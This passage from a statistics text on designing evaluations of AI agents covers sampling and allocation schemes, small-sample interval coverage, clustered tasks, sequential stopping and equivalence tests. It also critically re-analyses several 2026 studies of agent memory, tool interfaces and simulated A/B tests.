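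Newer results show that 3.5 is not a fixed limit. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) reduced the size of four benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They described each task by earlier agents' scores on it, then searched for a small set of tasks with the same mix of score patterns as the full benchmark. To check the method, they left out one agent at a time, chose the tasks using the others, and compared the omitted agent's estimated score with its score on the full benchmark. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.95.

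| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 295 | 50 | 5.9 times |
| CUA-World | 143 | 26 | 5.5 times |
| MyPCBench | 184 | 38 | 4.8 times |
| OSWorld2 | 63 | 52 | 1.2 times |

MyPCBench, which tests personalized computer use, is the closest of the four to an evaluation with users. The reduced sets preserve rankings, but they do not guarantee that small differences are detectable. On the 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% at low reasoning effort, with a spread of 1.8 points over five repeats, and 91.6% at its highest effort. The 0.8-point difference is well within that spread.

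A team that keeps only users of medium difficulty also stops measuring the average effect across all users. If memory raises scores by 0.10 for half of all users and does nothing for the rest, its average effect is 0.05. A test set made up mostly of users who benefit would give almost twice that. Earlier agents' scores may also fail to show which users would benefit from a new feature.

### Stratified sampling

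Stratified sampling reduces the number of users while keeping the sample representative. The team divides the population into groups (strata), for example by length of history, and samples from each one. If W(h) is group h's share of the population, σ(h) is the standard deviation of scores within it and n(h) is the number of users sampled from it, then:

estimated average = sum of W(h) × average of group h

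variance of the estimate = sum of W(h)² × σ²(h)/n(h)

Otero and Parapar used proportional sampling, which sets the sample size for group h to n(h) = n × W(h), where n is the total sample size and W(h) is the group's share of the population. Because the sample has the same mix of groups as the population, differences between group averages don't add to the variance of the estimate. Proportional sampling doesn't require knowing the groups' standard deviations in advance, and it is almost never less precise than simple random sampling.

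How much proportional sampling helps depends on what the team is estimating. Suppose half of the users in the running example are newcomers, for whom the plain agent averages 0.55, and half have long histories, for whom it averages 0.75. The difference between the groups accounts for 0.010 of the total variance of 0.050. Proportional sampling removes that part, so testing the agent's average against a fixed mark takes 126 users instead of 157.

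Proportional sampling helps much less in the paired test of memory, because taking the difference between each user's two scores already removes the stable differences between users. If memory raises scores by 0.01 for newcomers and 0.09 for users with long histories, proportional sampling lowers the variance of the paired differences only from 0.040 to 0.0384, so the team needs 121 users instead of 126.

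Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, takes more users from groups with more variable scores:

n(h) = n × W(h) × σ(h) / sum of W(k) × σ(k) over all groups k

Neyman allocation is worthwhile when the groups' standard deviations differ widely and the team knows roughly what they are. Suppose that 80% of users are newcomers and 20% have long histories, and that the difference between memory on and off has a standard deviation of 0.10 among newcomers and 0.40 among the rest. Proportional sampling gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.040 per user, so the test needs 126 users. Neyman allocation draws half of the sample from each group, which reduces the variance to (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40)² = 0.0256 and the number of users needed to 81.

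The team must still weight the two groups' averages by 80% and 20%, because a simple average of all 81 users would give far too much weight to those with long histories. Neyman allocation can also increase the variance when the standard deviations it uses are wrong. If both were really 0.20, taking half the sample from each group would give a variance 36% higher than proportional sampling would.

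When the cost per user differs between groups, the team should also divide each group's share by the square root of that cost. If users with long histories cost four times as much to set up and run, they should make up a third of the sample instead of half. Without good estimates of costs and standard deviations, proportional sampling is the safer choice.

### Do tests keep their promised error rates?

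The planning formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating averages as approximately normally distributed when samples are large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that intervals based on this approximation are usually much too narrow in small evaluations.

With right-or-wrong scores, the usual 95% confidence interval can be unreliable when a team tests few users. Suppose an agent succeeds for 90% of all users and a team tests 20. In 12% of such samples, the agent succeeds for every user, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which misses the true value. Including the other samples whose intervals miss it, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 88% of the time.

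Arawjo's simulations measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, for many kinds of data. For success rates between 2% and 98%, the usual 95% interval had an average coverage of 69% with 15 items, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. In samples from real benchmark results, which were less extreme, coverage was 85%, 93% and 95% at the same sample sizes. The Wilson interval, which does not shrink to zero width when all scores are the same, had coverage of about 95% or slightly more throughout. It is therefore a better choice for reporting a success rate from a small sample of users.

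For paired comparisons, Arawjo simulated data with no true difference and counted false positives. Four kinds of test are most relevant here:

- The paired t test divides the average difference by its standard error and allows for the uncertainty in that standard error.
- The bootstrap repeatedly draws users from the sample with replacement to see how much the average difference varies.
- The permutation test randomly reverses the sign of each user's difference to see how large an average could arise by chance.
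- Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior distribution, although the Bayesian bootstrap, used here for continuous scores, simply gives the users random weights.

The table gives false-positive rates for nominal 5% tests, with items replaced by users.

| Test | Continuous scores: 20 users | 50 users | 100 users | Right-or-wrong scores: 20 users | 50 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
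| Paired t test | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Bootstrap | 7.0% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Permutation test | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Bayesian method | 7.4% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 9.4% |

With continuous scores, the t test and the permutation test keep the false positive rate at its nominal level even with 20 users, although many of the simulated distributions were far from normal. The bootstrap gives too many false positives with 20 users, but the excess is small by 50. The excess arises because the bootstrap slightly underestimates the standard error and doesn't allow for uncertainty in that estimate.

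With right-or-wrong scores, the permutation test is very cautious. Its result depends only on users for whom one condition succeeds and the other fails. With five such users, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so the result cannot be significant. Averaged over Arawjo's simulated effects, the permutation test had 28% power, compared with 37% for the t test. The mid-p version of McNemar's test, which Arawjo recommends for such data, had 33%.

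The bootstrap has a larger problem with confidence intervals for paired right-or-wrong scores. Their average coverage was 63% with 15 items and 89% with 100. On real benchmark data, it was 83% and 96%. If the two conditions give the same result for every user in a sample, the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. This does not count as a false positive, but the interval misses any real difference.

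The paired Bayesian interval proposed by Bowyer and colleagues did much better, with average coverage of 99% at 15 items and 96% at 100. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, a simple formula with slightly better worst-case coverage (92% versus 89%), and reports that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items.

Arawjo advises against all bootstrap intervals below 100 items. This is sound for right-or-wrong scores but stricter than necessary for continuous scores, for which the ordinary bootstrap had 94% coverage with 50 items. For continuous scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences. The t test is still better for a team that wants to know the average effect, because a feature can have a positive average effect but a negative typical effect if it helps a few users greatly and slightly harms many others.

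Allowing for uncertainty in the standard error adds only about two users to a plan based on the normal distribution, so the running example's paired test needs 128 users instead of 126. A t test with 20 users is therefore valid for most continuous scores, but it can detect only large effects.

### Several tasks per user

These simulations treat every item as independent, so they do not cover evaluations in which each user supplies several tasks.

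Suppose each user in the running example has five different tasks, each run once with memory and once without. If a user's response to memory is the same on every task, the differences on two tasks correlate at 0.008/0.040 = 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, so a test that treats the tasks as independent uses a standard error about 25% too small. Assuming normally distributed differences, the false-positive rates of nominal 5% tests are:

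| Analysis | 20 users | 50 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of these tests, treating tasks as independent | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| t test on one average difference per user | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Permutation test that reverses all of a user's differences together | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Bootstrap that draws whole users | 7% | 6% | 5% |

A Bayesian model with vague priors that includes the differences in how users respond gives an interval close to that of the t test on user averages.

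Chandrahas's software bootstraps whole clusters. With only ten clusters, as in LoCoMo, the false-positive rate would still be about 10%. Averaging each user's task scores and running a t test on the averages is simpler and more accurate in small samples. When users have very different numbers of tasks, the team should decide beforehand whether to weight users or tasks equally.

For more complicated designs, a team can estimate power by simulation. It generates users, tasks and runs with the assumed variances and effect, applies the planned test, and repeats this several thousand times. The share of significant results is the estimated power. Repeating the simulation with no effect gives the false-positive rate. Chandrahas's software includes a basic version for right-or-wrong scores, with a setting for how strongly two models' results depend on shared difficulty.

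### Adding users until the result is significant

Agents make it easy to add more users after seeing the results. A team might test 20 users, find a p-value of 0.11, and run another 20 the same afternoon. If it stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, it has several chances to get a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in 1969. For a team that tests after every 20 users, the rates are:

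| Maximum number of users | Number of tests | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 40 | 2 | 8% |
| 100 | 5 | 14% |
| 200 | 10 | 19% |
| 400 | 20 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 32% |

With no maximum, the team would eventually find a significant effect even when none exists. Stopping early also exaggerates real effects, because the team tends to stop when the estimate is unusually high.

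Group sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, solve this by setting stricter thresholds in advance. In the O'Brien–Fleming design, early thresholds are very strict and the last is close to 5%. For the running example's paired test, with five looks at the data, the thresholds are:

| Users tested so far | Stop if p is below |
|---|---|
| 26 | 0.000005 |
| 52 | 0.0013 |
| 78 | 0.0084 |
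| 104 | 0.023 |
| 130 | 0.041 |

The total false-positive rate is 5% and the power is 80%. The maximum is 130 users, four more than in the fixed design. If the true effect is 0.05, the test stops after about 103 users on average. Pocock's design uses a constant threshold of about 0.016 at every look, which makes very early stopping more likely but raises the maximum to about 155 users.

A team that does not want to fix the number of looks can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. The team can look after every user and stop at any point. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, with one common type extending at least 3.03 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. The running example would need a maximum of about 240 users for 80% power, but the team could stop much earlier if the effect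 were large.

If a team is unsure only about the variance, a cheaper option is to plan one interim check and recalculate the sample size from the variance of the differences, without looking at their average. With continuous scores and a few dozen users at the check, this barely changes the false-positive rate. The adjustment has to be planned and made only once, because Webber and colleagues found that repeatedly adding topics until a test appeared to have enough power biased the experiment towards significant results.

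All these methods assume that users enter the test in random order. If the team starts with its most active customers and stops early, its result applies to those customers, not to the population it planned to study.

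## Controlled evaluations: what within-subject and factorial studies of agents could detect

Readers can also use the planning formulas to calculate the smallest effect that a published evaluation was likely to detect, given the number of users and the spread of their scores. This is most useful when researchers report no significant difference, since a small study can easily miss a real one.

### A flat result with 50 users

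Long purchase histories make a recommender more expensive to run because the model has to process them for every prediction. *Less is More* (Chauhan and Venkateswarlu, 2026) tested whether they also improve its predictions, using 50 users' logged purchases of office products on Amazon. Four language models each predicted every user's next purchase from the last 5, 10, 15, 25 and 50 items, for a total of 20 predictions per user and 1,000 overall. Each prediction was scored from 0 to 1, with 70% of the score based on words shared with the actual product and 30% on naming the right category.

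The average scores over the four models were 0.19, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, from the shortest history to the longest. Paired t tests of 5 against 50 items found no significant difference for any model. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares all five lengths at once, gave F(4,196) = 1.12 (p = 0.35). F divides the variation between the five averages by the variation expected from noise alone, so it is usually close to 1 when length has no effect. Chauhan and Venkateswarlu do not say whether this test used one model's scores or an average of all four. Prompts with five items were 88% shorter than prompts with 50, so Chauhan and Venkateswarlu conclude that developers can save that much "with no quality loss".

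For a given model and history length, users' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.10. The paper gives no within-user correlation ρ, so the minimum detectable effect (MDE) of the paired tests depends on an assumption:

| ρ | Standard error of the difference | MDE | MDE as a share of the average score (0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 13% |

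With ρ at 0.5, a typical value for different models on benchmark questions, the test could reliably detect only a change of about a fifth of the average score or more. It would have missed a change of a tenth about 70% of the time. A correlation of 0.8 is unlikely because it would have made the 0.02 changes in three of the four models significant, although rounding in the published averages makes this uncertain. The analysis of variance was no more sensitive. With ρ at 0.5, it could detect a gap of about 0.05 between the best and worst lengths if the other three lay midway between them.

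The t tests also did not detect a possible pattern. All four models scored higher with 10 items than with 5, by 0.01 to 0.03. The average gain of about 0.02 is between 1.6 and 3.2 standard errors, depending on how strongly users' gains correlate across models. This is weak evidence because the comparison was chosen from ten possible pairs of lengths after seeing the data, but it is a good reason to test 5 against 10 items on new users. Chauhan and Venkateswarlu treat the two lengths as interchangeable when they advise using "5–10 items".

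The users were also unusual, because each needed at least 51 purchases and only 189 of the dataset's 89,489 users had that many. The average user had 7.9 purchases, so the choice between 5 and 50 items rarely arises. The small pool also limits precision, since testing all 189 users would lower the MDE only to 0.020 with ρ at 0.5. Comparing 5 items with 24 would make 1,468 users eligible, and testing them all would lower the MDE to 0.007 at the same ρ.

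### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result does not rule out a large difference. To show that a difference is small, a researcher needs an equivalence test, like the one for comparing a sample of users with the full set. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than that margin.

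The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the true difference could be at or below the negative margin, and the other whether it could be at or above the positive margin. A researcher who can reject both possibilities can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This gives the same answer as the earlier check of the 90% confidence interval, because that interval leaves 5% on each side.

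If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires:

users = 8.56 × variance of users' differences / margin²

The 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.282)², where 1.645 is the threshold of a one-sided 5% test and 1.282 leaves each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing, so that both succeed 80% of the time. In the running example, showing that memory changes scores by less than 0.05 takes 8.56 × 0.040/0.0025 = 137 users, slightly more than the 126 needed to detect an effect of 0.05. With a margin of 0.02, it takes 856 users.

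Often the team only needs to know whether the cheaper option is worse by more than the margin, not whether it is better. A non-inferiority test for this lowers the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 8.56 to 6.18, so the team would need 99 users for a margin of 0.05 and 618 for a margin of 0.02.

A claim of no quality loss calls for a non-inferiority test. These are approximate 90% intervals for the four models in *Less is More*, using each model's own standard deviations and assuming a ρ of 0.5:

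| Model | Change from 5 to 50 items | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | −0.035 to 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.02 | −0.044 to 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.02 | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.02 | −0.043 to 0.003 |

Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.02, about a tenth of the average score. Every interval is more than 0.04 wide, so none could fit between −0.02 and 0.02, even if the observed change were zero. A test with this margin needs about 214 users, more than the dataset contains.

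The non-inferiority test uses only the upper limit, which is the largest plausible loss per user when the history shrinks from 50 items to 5. For three models it is below 0.02, because they scored slightly better with the short history. For GPT-4o-mini it is 0.040, or about a fifth of its score. The data therefore suggest that three of the models lose little, given an assumed correlation and a margin chosen afterwards, but they do not establish the general claim of no quality loss.

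*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who measured run noise) tested whether giving models a compact list of tools, with details on request, made the right tool harder to find than giving them a full description of every tool. Three models searched catalogs of 10 to 1,000 tools. The compact list saved about 4,000 tokens, and Wang decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 10 percentage points. Over 72 matched pairs, the compact list did 1.4 points better, with an interval from 0 to 4.2, so it passed.

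A margin of 10 points is generous, since an agent that lost the right tool in one task out of eleven would still meet it. The data support a somewhat stricter claim. A difference of 1.4 points is one pair out of 72. If the compact list did worse in none of the pairs, and the pairs were independent, the data would rule out a loss in more than about 4% of cases. But all three models worked on the same tasks, so the pairs are not independent and the true limit is higher.

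### Power calculated after the study

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) used an equivalence test with live users. For four months, 40 people chatted with an AI diary and rated each session from 1 to 7. The software randomly assigned each session one of seven kinds of memory, ranging from a summary of earlier conversations to the summary plus the full transcript. Each user experienced every condition, about six times on average. Sumida and colleagues excluded 11 users, nine of them because their ratings hardly varied, which left 29 users and 1,270 sessions.

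The assistant's accuracy on benchmark questions about past conversations rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full transcript. Average satisfaction in every other condition was within 0.06 standard deviations of a user's own ratings from the summary-alone average, and all six comparisons passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25. For a user whose ratings have a standard deviation of one point, this rules out an average change of more than a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. That is much better evidence of unchanged satisfaction than a non-significant difference, though it concerns only the benefit of adding more memory to a summary.

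The main analysis did not allow for differences in how users respond to memory. Sumida and colleagues estimated the variance of these responses separately, at 0.042. Including this variance raises the standard error of a comparison with 29 users from about 0.10 to 0.107, and extends the 90% interval for the largest difference to about 0.24, just inside the margin.

They also report that the study had 84.5% power to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations and 20.9% power to detect one of 0.10, and that detecting the smaller difference would take about 70 users. That is too few. A test has 20.9% power when the true effect is 1.15 standard errors and 80% power when it is 2.80, so reaching 80% would take (2.80/1.15)², or about six, times as many users as the study had, roughly 170. With 70 users, power would be about 43%. The 84.5% also looks optimistic, because the published standard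 errors of the conditions (0.07 to 0.08) imply about 70%.

Many statisticians object to calculating power after a study, especially when researchers use the effect they observed, because the result is then just the p-value in another form. In a two-sided 5% test, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an "observed power" of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.35 gives about 15%, so every non-significant result would seem to come from an underpowered study. Of two non-significant results, the one with the smaller p-value has the higher observed power, so it would seem to be better evidence that there is no effect, even though its data fit that conclusion less well.

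Sumida and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating power for two fixed effect sizes. The MDE of 0.04 for the tests in *Less is More* also avoids it, because an MDE depends on the spread of scores and the number of users but not on the observed change. These figures describe what a design can detect. After the data are collected, a confidence interval is more informative because it includes the result. High power to detect a difference of 0.25 means only that a difference of that size would probably have been significant, whereas the confidence intervals in *MemUse* exclude a difference that large.

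The study could still have missed a benefit that was concentrated in a few sessions. Only about 3.5% of sessions contained an explicit reference, by the user or the assistant, to an earlier conversation. If better memory raised satisfaction by half a standard deviation in those sessions and had no effect in the rest, the average effect would be about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to detect. The conditions also changed from session to session, so if a good memory improves someone's opinion of the assistant for several days, part of the benefit would be counted under the other conditions.

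Sumida and colleagues examined 48 sessions in which users mentioned or tested the assistant's memory. Users rated a session 0.56 standard deviations higher when the assistant drew on what they had said before. However, the sessions came from only 16 users, and the three analyses gave different results. The mixed model gave an interval from −0.07 to 1.19, a bootstrap of users gave 0.12 to 0.98, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.23. The mixed model's interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.9 standard deviations, so a significant estimate from a sample like this would probably be too high.

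### Large effects in small samples

A few users or tasks are enough to detect a feature's effect when the feature makes the difference between success and failure. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested memory in agents that handle customer support, IT operations and personal errands. Their unit is an arc, a series of about five sessions involving the same people or systems. The agent learns a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and needs it in a later one. An arc therefore resembles an evaluation user with a short history.

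Mishra and Mishra used ten arcs for each combination of three domains and three difficulty levels, and ran every arc under six conditions, from no memory to a full replay of earlier sessions. A pilot of 9,940 sessions cost $9.12, and a follow-up with three agent models brought the total to 23,440 sessions and $42.57. They published their hypotheses in advance, compared conditions on identical tasks, resampled whole arcs to get confidence intervals, and used Holm's correction for multiple tests.

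Without memory, the pilot agents failed every task that depended on an earlier fact. On the easiest tasks, every kind of memory raised the success rate by 55 to 100 percentage points, which is large enough to detect with only ten arcs. Differences between kinds of memory are harder to measure. When a fact had changed between sessions, an agent using GPT-4.1 scored 38 points higher with a summary rewritten after each session than with a search over stored text. The interval, based on 30 arcs, was 23 to 53 points, which implies an MDE of about 21 points. For single domains with ten arcs, the published intervals imply MDEs of about 20 to 35 points. These MDEs may be too low, because ten arcs are very few clusters for a bootstrap.

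The pilot also tested memories in which 30% of the stored records were out of date. A memory combining a fact store with text search lost 25 points, which was significant after correction. The fact store alone lost 20 points, which was significant before correction (p = 0.013) but not after. That p-value implies an MDE of about 23 points even without correction, so the pilot's failure to find significant harm from contradictory or irrelevant records is weak evidence that they are harmless.

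Mishra and Mishra describe text search as unpredictable, partly because its success rate on updated facts in customer support was 45%, 90% and 75% with three random seeds. Some of this variation is chance, because each rate comes from about 20 tasks. If the true success rate were 70%, the highest and lowest of three such rates would typically differ by about 17 points. The observed gap of 45 points is much larger, but it was the widest of nine gaps.

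The study could have used more arcs at little cost. Running 40 arcs instead of ten in all nine combinations would take 10,800 sessions per agent model and halve the minimum detectable effect (MDE). At the study's prices, those sessions would cost about $11 with the pilot's model, GPT-4.1 mini, and about $52 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The effects were also large in Wang's tests of tool interfaces. Agents that could resume an interrupted task recovered in all 72 matched pairs, while agents that could not resume never did. Clearer information about whether an action had taken effect reduced duplicate actions by 57 points, with an interval of 38 to 76. That interval implies a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of about 28 points, so the same number of pairs would usually miss an improvement of 10 or 15 points. Wang treats differences between models as exploratory because the analysis has only eight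 clusters of tasks.

### New requests and new kinds of request

*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) reports detectable effects alongside its results. Its agents recommend books to a simulated user who follows fixed rules. Each request comes in three versions, which together form a task family. In the first, the user states every requirement at the start; in the second, the user states most of them only when asked; and in the third, the user never states some of them. The main comparison covers 51 families, four agents and two search tools. Every agent handled every version with both tools, usually four times.

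How users revealed their requirements had a very large effect on success. On requests that the catalog could satisfy, the average success rate was 97.5% when users stated everything, 75.6% when agents had to ask, and 28.3% when some requirements stayed hidden. The effects of the two search tools, one that searches by keyword and one that filters by fields such as genre and year, were smaller. The table shows the advantage of filtering over keyword search in percentage points, with MDEs calculated from the published intervals and not corrected for multiple tests.

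| Agent | Advantage of filtering | 95% interval | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 7.1 | 3.0 to 11.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen | 18.7 | 11.7 to 25.9 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 | 2.5 to 11.6 | 6.5 |
| GLM | 4.2 | −0.7 to 9.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.2 | −8.4 to 6.0 | 10.3 |

The MDE of 6.0 agrees with Narasimhan and Narasimhan's figure of about 6 points. They give about 8 points for comparing two combinations of agent and search tool, and 14 when the comparison uses only requests with hidden requirements. The results for GLM and GPT-6.1 Sol are not significant, but both intervals include gains of 5 points or more. Without Qwen, the average advantage falls to 3.3 points, less than the study could reliably detect.

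A larger experiment, with 135 families and three agents, also tested an interaction. Increasing the catalog from 5,000 to 20,000 books lowered success by 4.2 points with keyword search and 0.8 points with filters. The interaction, which is the difference between these two drops, was 3.3 points before rounding, with an interval from 0.3 to 6.4. After correction for 11 tests, the p-value was 0.14. Even without the correction, the minimum detectable effect was 4.4 points, and detecting an interaction of 3.3 points with 80% power would take about 235 families.

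Each family follows one of 13 templates, such as a genre combined with a range of years. Resampling families gave a p-value of 0.0005 for the average advantage of filtering, while a test that treated each template as one unit gave 0.15. The data are therefore good evidence that filtering would help with new requests of the same 13 kinds, but not that it would help with other kinds. The effects of hidden and unstated requirements were large and consistent enough to be significant in both tests. A test of assistants has the same problem when its hundreds of users come from a few customer groups and the team wants to draw conclusions about new groups.

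### Factorial tests of an agent's parts

Factorial evaluations of agents often use tasks in place of users. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The tools were error messages from the Lean compiler, a search for definitions, and a first draft from a specialized model. Agents with each of the eight combinations of tools translated the same 400 theorems, and two language models judged whether each translation was faithful.

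Zhang and colleagues give 95% intervals for the main effects but not for the interactions. With three factors, an interaction contrast weights every cell twice as heavily as a main effect does, so doubling the main effects' standard errors gives rough intervals for the interactions. The table's units are percentage points of faithful translations.

| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
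| Compiler feedback | +32.3 | 28.7 to 35.9 | 5.1 |
| Search | +6.8 | 3.6 to 10.0 | 4.6 |
| First draft | +0.9 | −2.1 to 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Feedback × search | −11.1 | about −18 to −5 | about 9 |
| Feedback × first draft | −5.9 | about −12 to 1 | about 9 |
| Search × first draft | −0.4 | about −7 to 6 | about 9 |

The first interaction is well supported. Search added 12.4 points without compiler feedback and only 1.2 points with it, probably because error messages supply much of the same information. The second is less certain. Zhang and colleagues describe a "drafting penalty" because success was 2.0 points lower with first drafts when feedback was available, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so the data don't show that drafts do harm. Even 400 tasks per cell are too few to detect interactions of a few points.

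The cell with no tools also records only a single attempt, while in the other seven cells the agent worked in a loop of up to 24 steps. If the loop alone would have raised that cell's score by 4 points, each main effect is 1 point too high, and the interaction between feedback and search should be −9.1 instead of −11.1. The 400 theorems come from four textbooks, each covering a different field of mathematics. Compiler feedback added 53 points in complex analysis and about 20 in algebra and topology, so the average could be quite different for another set of fields.

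Ho and colleagues used far fewer tasks to test four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. They ran 17 tasks three times in each of the eight cells of a half-fraction factorial design, for a total of 408 runs. The score, from 0 to 1, measured similarity to a correct file. Retrieval from the simulator's documentation lowered the score by 0.037. The other three main effects were between −0.008 and +0.011.

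Ho and colleagues do not give intervals for these effects, but the spread between repeated runs implies a standard error of about 0.009 and a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 0.026. The harm from retrieval is clear for these 17 tasks, but effects of 0.01 were too small to detect. A reader can estimate the interactions from the published cell averages, but only as three confounded pairs. The largest estimate is −0.02, with an MDE of about 0.05, so an interaction as large as the effect of retrieval could easily have gone unnoticed.

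These calculations include run noise but not variation in the effects from task to task, which can be large. In a second experiment with 30 tasks for a different simulator, the final validity check raised the score by 0.168 and retrieval made almost no difference. Each task ran only once per cell, but the validity check's effect is large enough that it is unlikely to be noise.

The full adapter's gain on ten harder tasks is much less certain. The average score rose from 0.720 to 0.789, almost entirely because two tasks improved by 0.41 and 0.28, while changes in the other eight nearly cancelled out. A paired t test on the ten published task averages gives a p-value of about 0.18, and its MDE is about 0.15, about twice the observed gain. Ho and colleagues ran each task three times, but more runs of the same ten tasks would not show how often a new task would improve greatly.

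## Simulated users as their own controls

Researchers can show both versions of an assistant to the same simulated user without carryover, because they present each version to the persona in a separate call to the language model. They can't do this with a person, who cannot go back to never having used an assistant with memory after trying one. Researchers can also repeat either call as often as they like.

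Simulated users make a within-subject design possible even for tests that normally need separate groups of people. This design makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate applies to simulated users, who may respond differently from people.

### What pairing gained in 67 simulated tests

Online shops usually compare two versions of a page in an A/B test, which shows each version to a separate random group of customers. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past A/B tests of marketing content from a large shop. In each simulation, a general-purpose language model played 1,000 customers from the real test, using a profile of each one's past behaviour. Every simulated customer saw both versions, and the outcome was the share who clicked.

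Standard errors were on average about 2.4 times smaller than when each simulated customer saw only one version. Hut and Masoero do not report the within-user correlation ρ or the number of customers in the between-subject comparison. If that number was also 1,000, with 500 per condition, the standard formulas give:

2.4² = 5.76 = 2/(1 − ρ), so ρ is about 0.65

This is close to the 0.6 in the running example. But part of the gain comes from extra runs, because 1,000 customers who each see two versions require 2,000 runs instead of 1,000. With equal numbers of runs, the variance would fall by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.65), or about 2.9, and the standard error by about 1.7. These values are inferred from a rounded average. If the between-subject comparison had 1,000 customers per condition, both designs used 2,000 runs and ρ was about 0.83.

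Either value describes the simulator, so a team cannot use it to plan a test with live customers, whose behaviour may depend much less on their profiles.

Pairing improved accuracy much less. The simulation and the real experiment agreed on the direction of the effect in 65% of tests without pairing and 70% with it, a difference of about three tests out of 67. The standard error of the 70% is six percentage points. Always predicting a positive effect would have been right in 57% of tests. The real results were noisy too. Hut and Masoero estimate that two repetitions of the same real experiment would agree on direction only 69% of the time.

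The paper's two versions interpret the 70% differently. The conference version describes it as modest directional accuracy. The other version gives a safer interpretation, that the 70% is not clear evidence of any signal, partly because the simulator tended to predict positive effects and most of the historical effects were positive.

The simulated effects were also much too large, with an average error several times the median effect in the real tests. Hut and Masoero classified each result as launch, harmful or inconclusive, and the simulated and real results fell in the same category 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overestimated effects made the simulated results seem more conclusive than they should have, and a smaller standard error does not correct the overestimation.

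### Two kinds of error

Hut and Masoero divide the total error of a simulated test into two parts:

total error = approximation error + subsampling error

Subsampling error is the difference between the result for the sampled users and the result the simulator would give for all users. Simulating more users reduces it, and pairing or Neyman allocation can reduce it further. A larger sample does not change approximation error, which is the difference between the simulator's result for all users and the true effect on people.

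Approximation error arises partly because a profile seldom records what a customer wants today or what mood they are in, so even a perfect simulator would get some responses wrong. It also arises because the same model simulates every customer. If that model exaggerates the effect of the word "free" in a banner, it may do so for all 1,000 customers, and adding another 1,000 does not average the mistake out.

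Suppose the team in the running example tests memory on personas whose scores have the same variances as before. Memory has no effect on real users, but the simulator's approximation error favours memory by 0.02. The table shows what happens as the team adds personas, each run once under each condition.

| Personas | Standard error | Typical total error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
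| 50 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 11% |
| 126 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 20% |
| 500 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 89% |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 0.020 | over 99% |

With 5,000 personas, a typical p-value is about one in a trillion. This is valid evidence that the simulator responds to memory, but it gives no information about whether people do. Going from 500 personas to 5,000 lowers the typical error only from 0.022 to 0.020, while making a false conclusion about people almost certain.

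The approximation error also limits the simulation's accuracy. In this example, no number of personas can make it more accurate than a paired test of about 100 real users, which has a standard error of 0.02.

### Calibrating simulated users

Calibration means adjusting simulated responses to match human data. Hut and Masoero used data from before each test, when customers had seen only the old version. They simulated every customer's activity in that period and found that the simulated customers were more active than the real ones. They then fitted a correction curve and applied it to the simulated test. In 16 of the tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, after subtracting the noise in the real results, so the typical error fell by a factor of about nine.

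The correction made the size of the estimates much more accurate, but it may not have improved their direction. If every simulated outcome is yes or no, the correction multiplies the difference between the versions and its standard error by the same factor, so the sign and the p-value do not change. Predicting no effect in every test would also have removed the overestimates. Hut and Masoero have not yet combined calibration with the within-subject design.

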